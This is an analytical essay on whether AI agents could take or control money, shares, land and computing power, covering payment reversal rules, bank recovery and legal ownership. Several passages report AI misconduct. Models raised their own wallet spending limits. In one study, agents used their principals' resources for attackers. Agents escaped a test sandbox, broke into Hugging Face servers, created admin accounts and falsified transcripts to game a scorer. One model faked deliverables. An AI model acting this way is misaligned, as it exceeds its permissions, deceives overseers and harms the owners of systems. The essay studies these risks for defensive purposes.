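Several banks have responded by stopping outside agents from making payments. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab all announced this within one week in October. Schwab said it was blocking Muse, an agent from Meta, dozens of times a week. Mills adds that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents too. Banks still let approved services read balances, as they already do for budgeting apps.

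A bank's ban on agents works only when the bank can recognise them. It can stop a well-known company's product that identifies itself or behaves predictably, but an agent that imitates a person's typing and habits might get through. Read-only access is a stronger safeguard because the bank gives the agent a separate login that can't make payments. Even if the agent deceives its user or the bank's staff, it can't move money through that login. The safeguard fails if the customer also gives the agent the full login.

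The current restrictions may be temporary, because banks are also under commercial pressure to relax them. PYMNTS found that 37% of the heaviest AI users already treat AI as their main tool for managing money. JPMorgan and Schwab are introducing automated services of their own, and Bank of America is working with developers to decide who would pay when an agent causes a loss.

Robinhood, an American trading company, lets customers' agents trade from a separate account with a spending limit, and customers can shut the agent off with one tap, according to American Banker. If a customer puts $500 in that account, an agent that deceives everyone involved can spend only $500, unless it persuades the customer to add more. Robinhood's terms make the customer responsible for any losses.

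## Which assets can be recovered, and how quickly

A Robinhood customer whose agent loses $500 has to bear the loss. If a thief had charged $500 to her credit card, American law would have limited her liability to $50. The records could be equally accurate in both cases. How much an owner recovers depends on who can reverse that kind of transfer, what grounds they accept, and whether they act before the money is transferred again.

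### Rules for reversing a transfer

The table sets out the main rules in Britain and the United States. Fedwire is the American counterpart of CHAPS.

| What moved | Who can undo it | Accepted grounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card payment (US) | The card issuer | Unauthorised use, billing errors, goods that never arrived | Customer has 60 days from the statement to dispute an error; issuer has up to 90 days to decide |
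| Direct debit from a consumer's account (US) | The consumer's bank | The consumer did not authorise it | About 60 days |
| Instant payment | The receiving bank, if it agrees | Fraud or a mistake | The money may be gone in minutes |
| Large-value payment (CHAPS, Fedwire) | The receiving bank by agreement, or a court | Fraud or a mistake | Minutes by agreement, sometimes years in court |
| Shares (US) | The exchange cancels the trade, or the broker replaces the shares | An obviously wrong price, or an order the customer never gave | 30 minutes to challenge a trade; longer to replace shares |
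| Land (England) | HM Land Registry, a tribunal or a court | Forgery or another mistake | Months or years |
| Cryptocurrency | Whoever holds the private key | That person's consent | No procedure exists |

Card payments are easy to reverse because merchants continue to be paid through the card network. When a customer disputes a charge, her bank takes the money back from the merchant's bank, which can deduct it from the merchant's later sales. Money sent to a thief by instant payment can't be recovered this way, because the thief has no later sales to deduct it from.

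Large payments are final because reversing one could cause others to fail. Suppose bank A pays bank B £50 million and B uses the money to pay bank C. If A could cancel its payment that afternoon, B might be unable to cover its payment to C, and C might then fail to pay someone else. British law therefore protects a completed CHAPS payment even if the bank that sent it goes bankrupt the same day. A court can still order a thief to repay the sum, but the victim can recover only what the thief has left.

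Recovering a stolen transfer usually depends more on speed than on the formal rules. In 2023 the FBI's recovery team asked banks to freeze $758 million from about 3,000 reported thefts, and the banks froze $538 million, or 71%. Victims had reported these thefts quickly enough for a freeze to be worth trying. The frozen money was about 4% of the $12.5 billion that Americans reported losing to internet crime that year.

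### Stolen logins and tricked customers

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing rule, Regulation E, protect American consumers against unauthorised transfers. A transfer is unauthorised if someone else starts it without actual authority and the consumer gains nothing from it.

If a thief steals a customer's debit card and takes $2,000, she loses at most $50, provided she tells her bank within two business days of learning of the theft. If she takes longer, she may lose up to $500. If she still hasn't told the bank 60 days after it sends a statement showing the theft, she can also lose whatever the thief takes from then on. The bank has ten business days to investigate her claim, but can usually take up to 45 days if it provisionally puts the money back. If it refuses to pay, it has to prove that she authorised the transfer.

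These rules give consumers a strong reason to compare the bank's record with their own memory. They also make the outcome depend on who pressed the button:

- If an impostor persuades a customer to read out a login code and then uses it to take the money, US regulators treat the transfer as unauthorised, and she gets a refund.
- If the impostor persuades her to send the money herself, she authorised the transfer, and Regulation E gives her no right to a refund.
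- If she gives her login to someone who then takes more than she intended, the transfer counts as authorised until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions.

The last rule could leave people who share their passwords with AI agents with little protection. Congress wrote it in 1978 with relatives and employees in mind, and it refers to a "person", so courts may have to decide how it applies to software.

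Banks have a reasonable case for treating tricked customers differently. A bank that refuses a valid order breaks its promise to the customer, and it cannot know what she is thinking. Guaranteed refunds might also make customers careless or tempt them to report genuine purchases as fraud. But banks see thousands of payments and can spot patterns that no single victim could, and one of them opened the account that received the money.

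Britain has found the second argument more persuasive. Since October 2024, banks there have had to refund most individuals whom fraudsters trick into sending a Faster Payments or CHAPS transfer, up to £85,000 and normally within five working days. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, so the receiving bank has a reason to scrutinize its own customers. A bank can refuse a claim if the victim was grossly negligent. The rule doesn't recover money from the thief, though. If an AI agent deceived a million people out of £10,000 each, British banks would owe their customers £10 billion, whether or not they recovered the stolen money.

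Companies have weaker protection. Under US state commercial law on wire transfers, a company usually bears the loss from a transfer it never ordered if its bank followed, in good faith, a reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed on. The company can avoid the loss by proving that the intruder did not get in through its staff or systems. It could not prove this if an agent had broken into its network and used its real credentials.

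### Shares and land

Shares are easier to restore than money because one share in a company is as good as another. If a broker sells a customer's shares on a forged order, American law requires the broker to replace them with the same number of shares and pay any dividends the customer missed. The buyer, who bought the shares in good faith on an exchange, keeps them.

This partly answers Geoffrey Hinton's fear that an attacker could sell his shares and leave him with nothing. Canadian provinces have similar laws, so his bank would owe him replacement shares. But if an attacker sold every customer's shares and moved the proceeds abroad, the bank might not be able to afford to replace all the shares.

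Land is the hardest asset to steal permanently because it can't leave the country. In most American states a forged deed is void, and even an innocent buyer gets no title from it. Under English law, however, someone who registers a forged transfer becomes the legal owner until the registry or a court corrects the entry, and an innocent buyer who is living in the house is harder to remove. Whoever loses the house can normally claim compensation from the registry.

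A human fraudster who sells someone else's house wants the buyer's money rather than the house. The money arrives as an ordinary bank payment and may be gone within hours. An agent that wanted the house itself would have to keep up the forgery for years.

### A ledger that nobody can correct

Marino and Juels trace the difference between bank money and cryptocurrency to how a blockchain accepts changes. The network's computers must agree before adding a transaction, and nobody can erase it afterwards. To stop payments, a government would have to control a majority of those computers, which is hard.

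The same permanence applies to *smart contracts*, programs on a blockchain that hold cryptocurrency and pay it out automatically when certain conditions are met. Usually even the person who wrote one can't change or delete it. Marino and Juels worry that an agent could publish a fraudulent contract that kept attracting victims long after people shut the agent down. A bank, by contrast, can close a fraudster's account.

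Authorities' control over the exchanges matters less as more people accept payment in *stablecoins*, which are dollar-linked tokens. Marino and Juels cite an estimate that people in Turkey make annual stablecoin payments worth more than 4% of the country's GDP. An agent that could pay for computing power in stablecoins would need a bank less. But issuers can freeze stablecoins, so the tokens that are most useful for buying things are also among the easiest to block.

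People can reverse a theft on a blockchain, so Marino and Juels go slightly too far when they write that no entity has the power to undo one. In June 2016 a thief drained about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, from an investment fund called The DAO. The fund's own code made the thief wait several weeks before moving the money elsewhere. During that time, most of the people who ran the network agreed to adopt new software that returned the ether to investors. A minority refused and still run the old ledger as a separate currency. Returning the ether took an unusual delay and a decision by thousands of people.

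Because reversal is so rare, Marino and Juels want safeguards before an agent receives any cryptocurrency. They suggest spending limits, a rule that several parties must sign each transfer, and human approval of unusual payments, though they accept that an agent might deceive the person approving them. Spending limits may also be weak, since Charles (2026), in *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission*, reports that nine out of ten AI models raised their own limits on wallets from the company Circle without a human's permission. He gives no details of the test, so it's unclear whether the models bypassed a real barrier or used a setting that someone had left open to them.

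### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in ether from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit required several people, including its chief executive, Ben Zhou, to approve any transfer from the wallet, and all of them approved this one.

Bybit's approvers used another company's software to see what they were signing. Attackers had altered it to show a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets while the approvers signed away control of the funds. This was a common-cause failure, since a third or fourth approver using the same software would have seen the same false transfer. An approver who had checked the transaction on a device from a different supplier might have caught the deception.

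The public ledger recorded the theft perfectly. Anyone could watch the ether move, and Bybit offered a reward to people who helped to freeze it. Two months later, Zhou reported what had happened to the money:

| Status in April 2025 | Share of the stolen money |
|---|---|
| Investigators could still trace it | 68.6% |
| Investigators had lost track of it | 27.6% |
| Exchanges or issuers had frozen it | 3.8% |

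The frozen share was worth less than $60 million. The FBI's 71% figure for bank transfers comes from a favourable selection of cases, but the gap is too large for selection alone to explain. Banks' power to freeze accounts probably explains much of the rest.

Some people in the industry asked Ethereum to reverse the theft, as it had done with one in 2016, but its developers said this was no longer practical. The thieves had faced no waiting period and had begun moving the ether at once, so undoing the theft would also have meant undoing honest people's trades. Bybit's customers kept their balances because the exchange borrowed and bought enough ether to replace what it had lost.

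### Restoring a bank's balances

After the Bybit theft, the records were still accurate even though the money was gone. If someone tampered with a bank's records on a large scale, the balances themselves would be wrong, and the bank would have to work out what they should be.

American banks created a scheme called Sheltered Harbor for this purpose, after exercises in which they rehearsed a severe cyberattack. It works as follows:

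1. Every night, a bank or the company that runs its systems copies its customers' account data into a standard format.
2. It encrypts the copy and puts it in a vault that is separate from its network and designed so that nobody can alter or delete what is inside.
3. If the bank cannot restore its own systems, it loads the copy onto another platform that it has arranged in advance, so customers can see their balances and reach some of their money.

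The standard format matters because a backup that only the bank's own software can read is of little use while that software is down. But the scheme depends on the bank noticing the attack promptly. If an agent starts changing balances on Monday and the bank notices on Friday, the copies from Monday to Thursday contain false figures. Sunday night's copy is sound, but it lacks several days of genuine payments.

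The bank would have to add those payments back using records held by others. Other banks have records of what they sent and received, the Federal Reserve has its daily statements, and card networks and employers have their own files. Payments between two customers of the same bank would be the hardest to rebuild, because no outside institution recorded them. The bank would have to rely on customers' receipts and messages for these, and some customers would lie.

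A vault also can't recover money that has already left the bank. If an agent raised a customer's balance by $1 million and wired the money elsewhere before anyone noticed, restoring Sunday's ledger would show that the customer never had the money, but the bank would still be missing $1 million.

Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *Banks Are Embracing AI* that American and European regulators are examining banks' use of AI agents and how well banks could recover from a serious disruption.

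### State registers in Estonia, Ukraine and South Korea

Under a 2017 agreement with Luxembourg, Estonia keeps copies of its most important state registers in a data centre there that has legal protections similar to an embassy's. The copies include the land, business and population registers, and would let the Estonian state keep working if an invader or a cyberattack destroyed the originals.

Keeping a copy in Luxembourg protects Estonia's records against fire and invasion, but if the copy updates automatically, a forged change in Tallinn would appear there too. To undo the change, Estonia would need older versions that later updates can't overwrite. Without the servers' embassy-like status, a foreign court or police force might claim the right to seize or inspect them.

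On 19 December 2024, hackers disabled dozens of registers run by Ukraine's justice ministry, including those for property, companies, births and marriages. The government blamed Russia. A pro-Russian group claimed to have wiped the data and the backups, including copies in Poland. The ministry expected to restore the main services in about two weeks. In the second half of January, about a month after the attack, it announced that all the registers were working again.

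The hackers disrupted the registers but gained no land. While the property register was down, no one could record a sale, genuine or forged. Officials recorded births and marriages on paper. The month-long recovery is somewhat encouraging, because a country at war restored its registers despite a determined enemy. It is weaker evidence about subtle tampering, because officials knew at once that something was wrong and did not have to work out which of millions of plausible entries in the property register were false.

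On 26 September 2025, a battery caught fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, during work to move the batteries. Officials eventually counted 709 systems out of service. Only about a fifth were running after a week, but officials had restored more than 95% by mid-November.

Some data was never recovered. The fire destroyed G-Drive, a shared service that held 858 terabytes of civil servants' working files, and no other copy existed. Officials said the service had been too large to back up. Many computers in the building had kept spare copies of their data on other machines, but a fire can destroy every machine in a room. An ordinary accident destroyed the only copy of these files, so an institution's claim to have backups should be tested before anyone relies on it.

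### Could investigators claw the money back?

In October 2026, people who follow AI disagreed about whether the authorities could recover money that AI agents had taken. One side argued that they could, because the recipients are known. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the AI podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, doubted that investigators could make sense of the logs, which would be vast and might have been falsified by the agents.

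Recovering money can be slow and uncertain even when the recipient is known. In August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent them almost $900 million by mistake. Every recipient was a known financial firm, and nobody disputed the amount. Some returned the money, but others kept about $500 million, arguing that Revlon owed it to them anyway. A judge agreed with them in 2021, but an appeals court reversed that decision in September 2022, more than two years after the mistake. Honest recipients of money from an AI agent, such as a company that had sold it servers, might have an even better claim to keep it.

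Labenz's objection overstates the importance of the attacker's own logs. Investigators would need those logs to reconstruct what an agent did inside a bank's computers and why. But they would mainly need the receiving banks' payment records to find the money, and the agent would have to falsify those separately.

Bernard Madoff's investment firm, which collapsed in 2008, had for decades sent customers false statements showing trades that never took place. Irving Picard, the lawyer who unwound the firm, disregarded the statements and calculated what each customer had paid in and taken out. Customers who had withdrawn more than they invested had to give back some of the difference, which went to those who had lost money. After about 15 years, Picard had recovered more than $14 billion of the roughly $20 billion that customers had lost.

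A large recovery is therefore possible even when the main record is fabricated, if someone can reconstruct the cash flows from other sources. The time it took supports Labenz's pessimism. Madoff's customers were also mostly real people and funds with assets to pursue. If the money had gone to shell companies that an agent emptied the same day, investigators could still have used Picard's method to identify exactly whom to sue, but they would have collected almost nothing.

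### Many institutions at once

How quickly false transfers can be reversed depends on how many people are available to investigate them. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack creates 500,000 false transfers and that a trained investigator needs two hours to settle each one. Five thousand investigators working seven hours a day would finish in about six weeks, while 500 would need more than a year. Defenders could use AI to sort the cases faster, but they would first need to be sure that the attacker had not compromised the AI.

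The cases would also depend on one another. If a false payment passed through four banks, the fourth could not safely return it until it knew whether the first three agreed on where it came from. The banks might also all be waiting for help from the same companies. Boris Vujčić, vice president of the European Central Bank, warned in November 2026 that financial institutions rely on a limited group of technology vendors for critical services, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

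Exchanges have corrected thousands of transactions in a day when one simple rule covered them all. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, and some shares sold for a cent. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel the more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60% away from the shares' prices just before the crash.

A rule that cancels trades only when prices have moved far enough will miss many real errors. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders. Most of the prices had not moved far enough to qualify, so the exchange cancelled trades in only a handful of shares, and Knight lost about $440 million. A capable AI agent that understood the rules could make its transfers look ordinary, and someone would then have to decide case by case whether to reverse them.

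### Freezing the system

Banks and governments can stop all payments to gain time and keep stolen money where it can be recovered. A freeze would probably prevent a large seizure if it came soon enough, but it would also stop wages, rent and food deliveries, causing disruption on a scale that few thieves could.

Past bank closures suggest that a country can survive one, though not without hardship. In March 1933, President Roosevelt closed every American bank for a week and let the soundest reopen first. When they did, people brought back much of the cash they had withdrawn. Greece closed its banks for three weeks in 2015 and limited withdrawals to €60 a day, and some restrictions lasted until 2019. A strike closed Ireland's main banks for about six months in 1970. People kept paying with cheques that no bank could clear, and shopkeepers and publicans accepted them from customers they knew.

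Ireland's experience is the most hopeful, but it relied on paper and personal acquaintance when far fewer purchases went through a computer. A British household today with little cash and no chequebook would have trouble buying food after a few days. Officials would also have to end the freeze at some point, and if they reopened the banks before correcting the balances, the thief could move the money. Keeping the banks closed until then would hurt ordinary people, and an attacker who wanted only to cause harm would have succeeded without taking anything.

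Blocking only the suspicious accounts causes less disruption than a wider freeze, because other customers can keep using theirs. British banks may also now hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reason to suspect fraud. Such targeted freezes work only if the bank can tell which accounts are suspicious, and a falsified ledger makes that harder.

### Runs driven by AI agents

A freeze at one bank might frighten customers at others. Banks lend out or invest most of the money they take in, so even a sound bank can't repay all its depositors at once. In a *bank run*, each depositor withdraws for fear that the others will withdraw first. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and asked for another $100 billion for the next day. Regulators closed the bank on the morning of 10 March.

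Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that AI agents could make this much faster. In a passage that Charles quotes, Barr said agents could move a customer's money as soon as they noticed a better interest rate or a sign of trouble, "potentially accelerating runs that unfold in minutes". According to EconoTimes, he also said traders' AI models might react alike to the same news because they come from a small group trained on overlapping data. Deposits could likewise move together if millions of customers used a few popular agents.

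A run of this kind can happen without theft or a hostile AI. The customers would have authorised the agent, the transfers would be genuine and the ledgers would balance, so the banks would have no grounds for reversing the transfers. A hostile agent might also start a run by falsifying a few accounts at one bank and making sure that people found out, which is much easier than keeping a forgery secret.

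Households have a strong everyday incentive to let AI assistants move their cash. Apollo's *Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?* notes that assistants could soon move it from checking accounts, which pay an average of 0.1%, to accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5%. On $10,000, the higher rate would earn at least $320 more a year. Apollo is an investment firm that sells alternatives to bank deposits, so it has an interest in the idea. If deposits moved slowly, banks would have time to raise their own rates.

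Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, reports that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia are obstacles to a bank run by AI agents any time soon. Inertia is the weaker obstacle, since a customer who has told an agent to look after her savings doesn't have to do anything more. The bans that several large American banks placed on outside agents in October would also slow a run while they last.

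## Whether control requires ownership

An AI assistant that moves a customer's savings decides where the money goes, even though the account stays in her name. People also often control assets they don't own. The chief executive of a large company may own a tiny fraction of its shares and still direct its staff, factories and cash until the board dismisses her. An agent that gained power this way would leave every ownership record correct, so comparing the records wouldn't expose it. Its power would depend on how easily it could get the use of other people's assets and how long it could keep using them once the owners objected.

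### Borrowing another agent's access

Companies now give AI agents access to servers, paid services, email and internal approvals. In *Beyond Direct Access*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether an outsider could exploit that access without holding the resource or its password. They call this *resource hijacking*. For example, an organisation might let its agent use the organisation's processors to test official code, and an outsider might get the agent to train a personal model on those processors.

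The researchers used a language model to generate 300 scenarios and 900 requests covering computing power, permissions, budgets, official identities, private information and channels of communication. They tested four models on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model operate a computer. Local programs imitated the services, and logs recorded whether the agent had actually used the resource. A language model judged the cases that the logs did not settle.

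The researchers compared two versions of an attack, keeping the resource, the attacker's goal and the agent's tools the same. The only difference was whether the attacker tried to obtain the resource or the means of controlling it, or instead tried to get the agent to use the resource on the attacker's behalf.

| Model | Attacker obtained the resource | Agent used it for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
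| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.4% | 84.1% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 7.6% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.6% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3.4% | 82.8% |

The agents rarely gave the resource away, but they usually did the work. An owner who checked only for stolen passwords would have found nothing wrong.

Comparing her logs with her supplier's invoice would not help her much either, because both would accurately show the same job. To catch the misuse, she would have to compare the agent's jobs with a separate list of authorised work.

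The researchers built a defence along these lines, called ResGate. Before the agent starts, a small model identifies which resource the request would use, and ordinary code checks whether that requester may use it. With DeepSeek's model, ResGate cut the attackers' average success rate from 84.1% to 23.6%. The agent still completed 89.3% of legitimate tasks, almost as many as without the defence. The best of three existing defences let attackers succeed 55.1% of the time and blocked many more legitimate tasks. But the researchers assumed that ResGate's source for the requester's identity was trustworthy. An attacker who had logged in as an authorised employee might have passed the check.

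A local test environment can't show how long such misuse would last. The imitation services had no owner to question a bill and no supplier to suspend an account. Each test was a single request with a five-minute limit, so the results measure how often an agent begins to serve an attacker, but not how much the attacker could gain before someone intervened. The researchers also hijacked two agents they had set up themselves on real platforms. This shows that the problem is not confined to simulations, but it is little evidence of how common the problem would be.

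The lower rate for Gemini-3.5-Flash provides limited reassurance, because the agent never used the resource in 83% of its failed cases and objected on grounds of safety or authority in only 5%. A more competent version that objected just as rarely might serve strangers more often.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents escaped a test environment and took over computers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other people. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into software, with some of their safeguards switched off. The environment was supposed to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet.

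OpenAI let two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spend six days on its premises studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They had found a way to produce the right answers anyway, but believed that the automated scorer would reject answers obtained improperly. According to METR, their main motive for the attack seemed to be to learn how the scorer worked, and OpenAI had never put in place the check they were worried about.

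OpenAI (2026) had given a different motive in its first statement on 21 July, saying that the models broke in to obtain test solutions. METR's explanation is better supported, because its investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. But to analyse so much text, they had to rely on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says it disclosed any important removals there.

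In its later technical report, OpenAI says that the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private collections of code. Neither company reports that the agents took any money, shares or land. Hugging Face still owned its servers. It rebuilt the affected ones and replaced the stolen credentials, but it could not undo the copying of its data. Information is unusual in that a thief can keep a copy while the owner's copy and records remain intact.

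The activity came to light through separate discoveries at the two companies:

- On 27 June and 5 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised alerts about earlier misbehaviour by agents in the same kind of test. After the first alert, staff decided that the test could continue. After the second, they took the compromised system offline and made some repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July.
- Hugging Face detected the intrusion with AI-assisted monitoring of its own systems and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible.
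- On 19 July, a new alert led OpenAI to investigate again. The next day it found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in.

Matching the credentials was a form of reconciliation, and it worked because the two companies had collected their evidence independently. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. Investigators therefore did not have to rely only on the agents' transcripts, which the agents had looked for ways to falsify. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

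Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also broken into real systems during testing.

This is strong evidence that agents can use other people's computers without permission and without changing ownership records. It's much weaker evidence that they could turn such use into lasting power. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and the attack wound down after many of their runs ended on 12 July, so Hugging Face did not have to remove an agent that was trying to stay.

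On 19 July, agents inside OpenAI running a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI's staff then deleted 22 administrator accounts that its models had created, which the company's own system had recognised as legitimate until then. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible, but four days later it found and shut down another version from the same family.

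An agent could also hold on to a large amount of computing power without keeping any one machine for long. Suppose it gains control of 100 servers a day and owners take ten days on average to shut it out. It would then control about 1,000 servers at any time. If owners took one day, it would control about 100. If they all fixed the flaw that let it in, it would soon have none.

### Earning money by paid work

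An agent with an honest income could rent servers under an ordinary contract, and the owner would have no reason to shut it out. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measured how much freelance work AI agents could do to a professional standard. It used 240 projects that people had already completed, such as architectural plans, animations and data analyses. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each agent received the client's brief and files, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

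The best agent's success rate on the projects rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. It was 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that a new model, Fable 5, had reached 15.8% by July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about twice the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

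The index measures the quality of the work rather than the ability to run a business. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required dealing with people, and no client paid the agents. An agent that wanted an income would also have to find clients, answer their questions and pass the identity checks that the models failed in RepliBench. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. The two results are compatible, since a freelancer can earn money from some jobs without being good enough to hire permanently.

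By a rough calculation, the income would probably be modest at first. The 240 projects were worth about $144,000, or $600 each on average. If Fable 5.2 succeeded equally often on projects at all prices, and clients paid only for acceptable work, it would receive about $248 per attempt. In its July tests, the Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. If Fable 5.2 spent the full $150, it would make about $98 per attempt on average, but it would lose money on a $200 project, where the expected payment is $83. To make $100 million, it would need to attempt about a million average projects, and that much extra supply would push prices down. An agent that could predict which jobs it would do well would earn more.

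The agent would also earn more from clients who checked its work carelessly. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human judges with an AI judge, the acceptance rate for GPT-5.5's work rose from 6.3% to 17.9%. In one architectural project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a room whose 3D model was malformed. A client who let an AI check the delivery might have paid for it.

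### Exploiting rules instead of records

People have long made fortunes by following rules in ways the rule-makers never intended. Bruce Schneier argues in *The Coming AI Hackers* (Belfer Center, 2021) that AI systems will find loopholes in tax and financial law much as they find flaws in software. In one of his examples, technology companies combined Irish and Dutch subsidiaries to move profits to places with little or no tax. He cites an estimate that American companies avoided nearly $200 billion in US taxes in 2017.

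An agent that wanted to keep what it gained would do better to use a legal loophole than to steal. When someone uses a loophole, the tax returns, company registers and bank ledgers can all be accurate. The bank then has no false entry to correct, and whoever receives the money has good legal title to it. Legislators can close the loophole, but the change usually applies only to future transactions.

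Governments respond to some problems in their laws much faster than to others. After Congress limited the deduction for property taxes starting in 2018, some taxpayers tried to pay their 2018 bills in 2017. The American tax authority ruled before the year ended that this was mostly invalid. But the same law contained a mistake that left some bereaved military families with unexpected tax bills of $10,000 or more, and Congress took two years to correct it. Schneier doubts that governments could cope if AI systems found hundreds or thousands of loopholes at once.

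Schneier expected financial markets to be affected first, because computers can process their rules easily. He thought ambiguity would protect most other institutions for a long time, since an AI would struggle with laws that people can read in several ways. This second prediction is much less convincing now, because he was writing about models like GPT-3, and Anthropic now sells Fable 5.2 for ambiguous problems that take days.

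Ambiguity also protects institutions, and better AI does not remove that protection. A judge can interpret a tax rule according to its purpose, and British and American courts can disregard some transactions whose only aim is to avoid tax. An agent may find a clever literal reading, but it can't make a judge accept it.

Accurate paperwork can hide other kinds of rule-breaking, as one of Schneier's examples shows. Volkswagen programmed its cars to recognise an official emissions test and to run cleanly only while it lasted. The test results were not forged, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the deception by measuring the exhaust on the road, where the software was not designed to detect a test. A regulator who wanted to know what an AI-run company was doing might also have to measure something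 the company had not prepared for, because its filings could all be accurate.

Loopholes also enrich whoever legally owns the proceeds, and Schneier expects those owners to be the people who already have wealth and control the AI. If an investor's agent finds a tax loophole, the investor becomes richer, and the agent gains power only if it can decide how to spend the investor's money.

### Someone has to answer for the property

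The main argument that ownership matters is that most valuable assets need an owner whom the law can hold responsible. British and American law does not treat an AI system as a person that can own things. Banks open accounts only for customers they have identified. Every British company must have at least one human director, and in November 2025 Britain began requiring directors to verify their identities. An agent therefore needs people to hold land, companies or large bank balances for it, and the police can question those people, prosecute them or offer them a deal.

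The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that company law in some American states would let software run a company that has no human members. Other lawyers disagree, and the idea remains largely theoretical. Even if Bayern is right, the company would need a bank willing to serve it, and a state could change its law or dissolve the company.

Large holdings also attract attention. An investor who acquires more than 5% of a company listed in the United States must disclose it, and competition authorities review large mergers before they go through. The rule adds together the shares of investors who act as a group, although officials first have to discover the group. An agent could probably own a few servers through a friendly company for years without anyone asking questions, but it would have much more trouble buying a national bank or a large share of a country's farmland unnoticed.

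If officials do object, they can stop recognizing an owner whose title is valid. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Nobody disputed that the money was Russia's, but the institutions that held it stopped carrying out Russia's instructions. Neither accurate records nor a large army enabled Russia to spend it. An AI agent with a few human allies would normally be in a far weaker position.

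The Russian case also shows why ownership is a poor measure of power. The records named Russia as the owner throughout, but Russia lost control because other people refused to act on them. Conversely, an agent could gain control if people followed its instructions even though the records named someone else. Both outcomes depend on whom the staff of banks, data centres and government offices obey.

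### When accountability would fail

Legal responsibility protects an asset only if the responsible person understands what is happening. OpenAI had the legal right to stop its tests on 27 June, and its staff could have done so within minutes. They let the agents continue because the people in charge had not understood why the message board mattered. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. A company director who signs whatever an AI system prepares would be in a similar position. The courts could punish her afterwards, but the threat of punishment would not make her notice a hidden purpose in time.

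Accountability also works slowly. An agent that needs a data centre only for a weekend could finish before a court ordered it out. This is a serious weakness if a weekend is enough to do irreversible harm or copy valuable data. It matters less if the agent needs years to build factories or an armed force, because the authorities would have many chances to intervene.

Control of some assets, such as cryptocurrency, depends little on legal recognition that authorities could withdraw. A government might also shelter an agent and refuse to enforce foreign court orders, as North Korea does with its hackers. The agent would then depend on that government, which could seize its servers or switch them off.

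The most serious failure would occur if officials recognised the danger but could not act without causing unacceptable harm. Sabien argues that people will become too dependent on AI to remove it. This dependence could extend to enforcement. Suppose a court orders a power company to disconnect an agent that runs its network. If the company has no staff who can run the network manually, obeying the order could cause a blackout. If the police use the same agent to decide which cases to investigate, they may never ask for an order. A power company can test whether it could take back control by running its network without the agent for a day, before it has any reason to distrust the agent.
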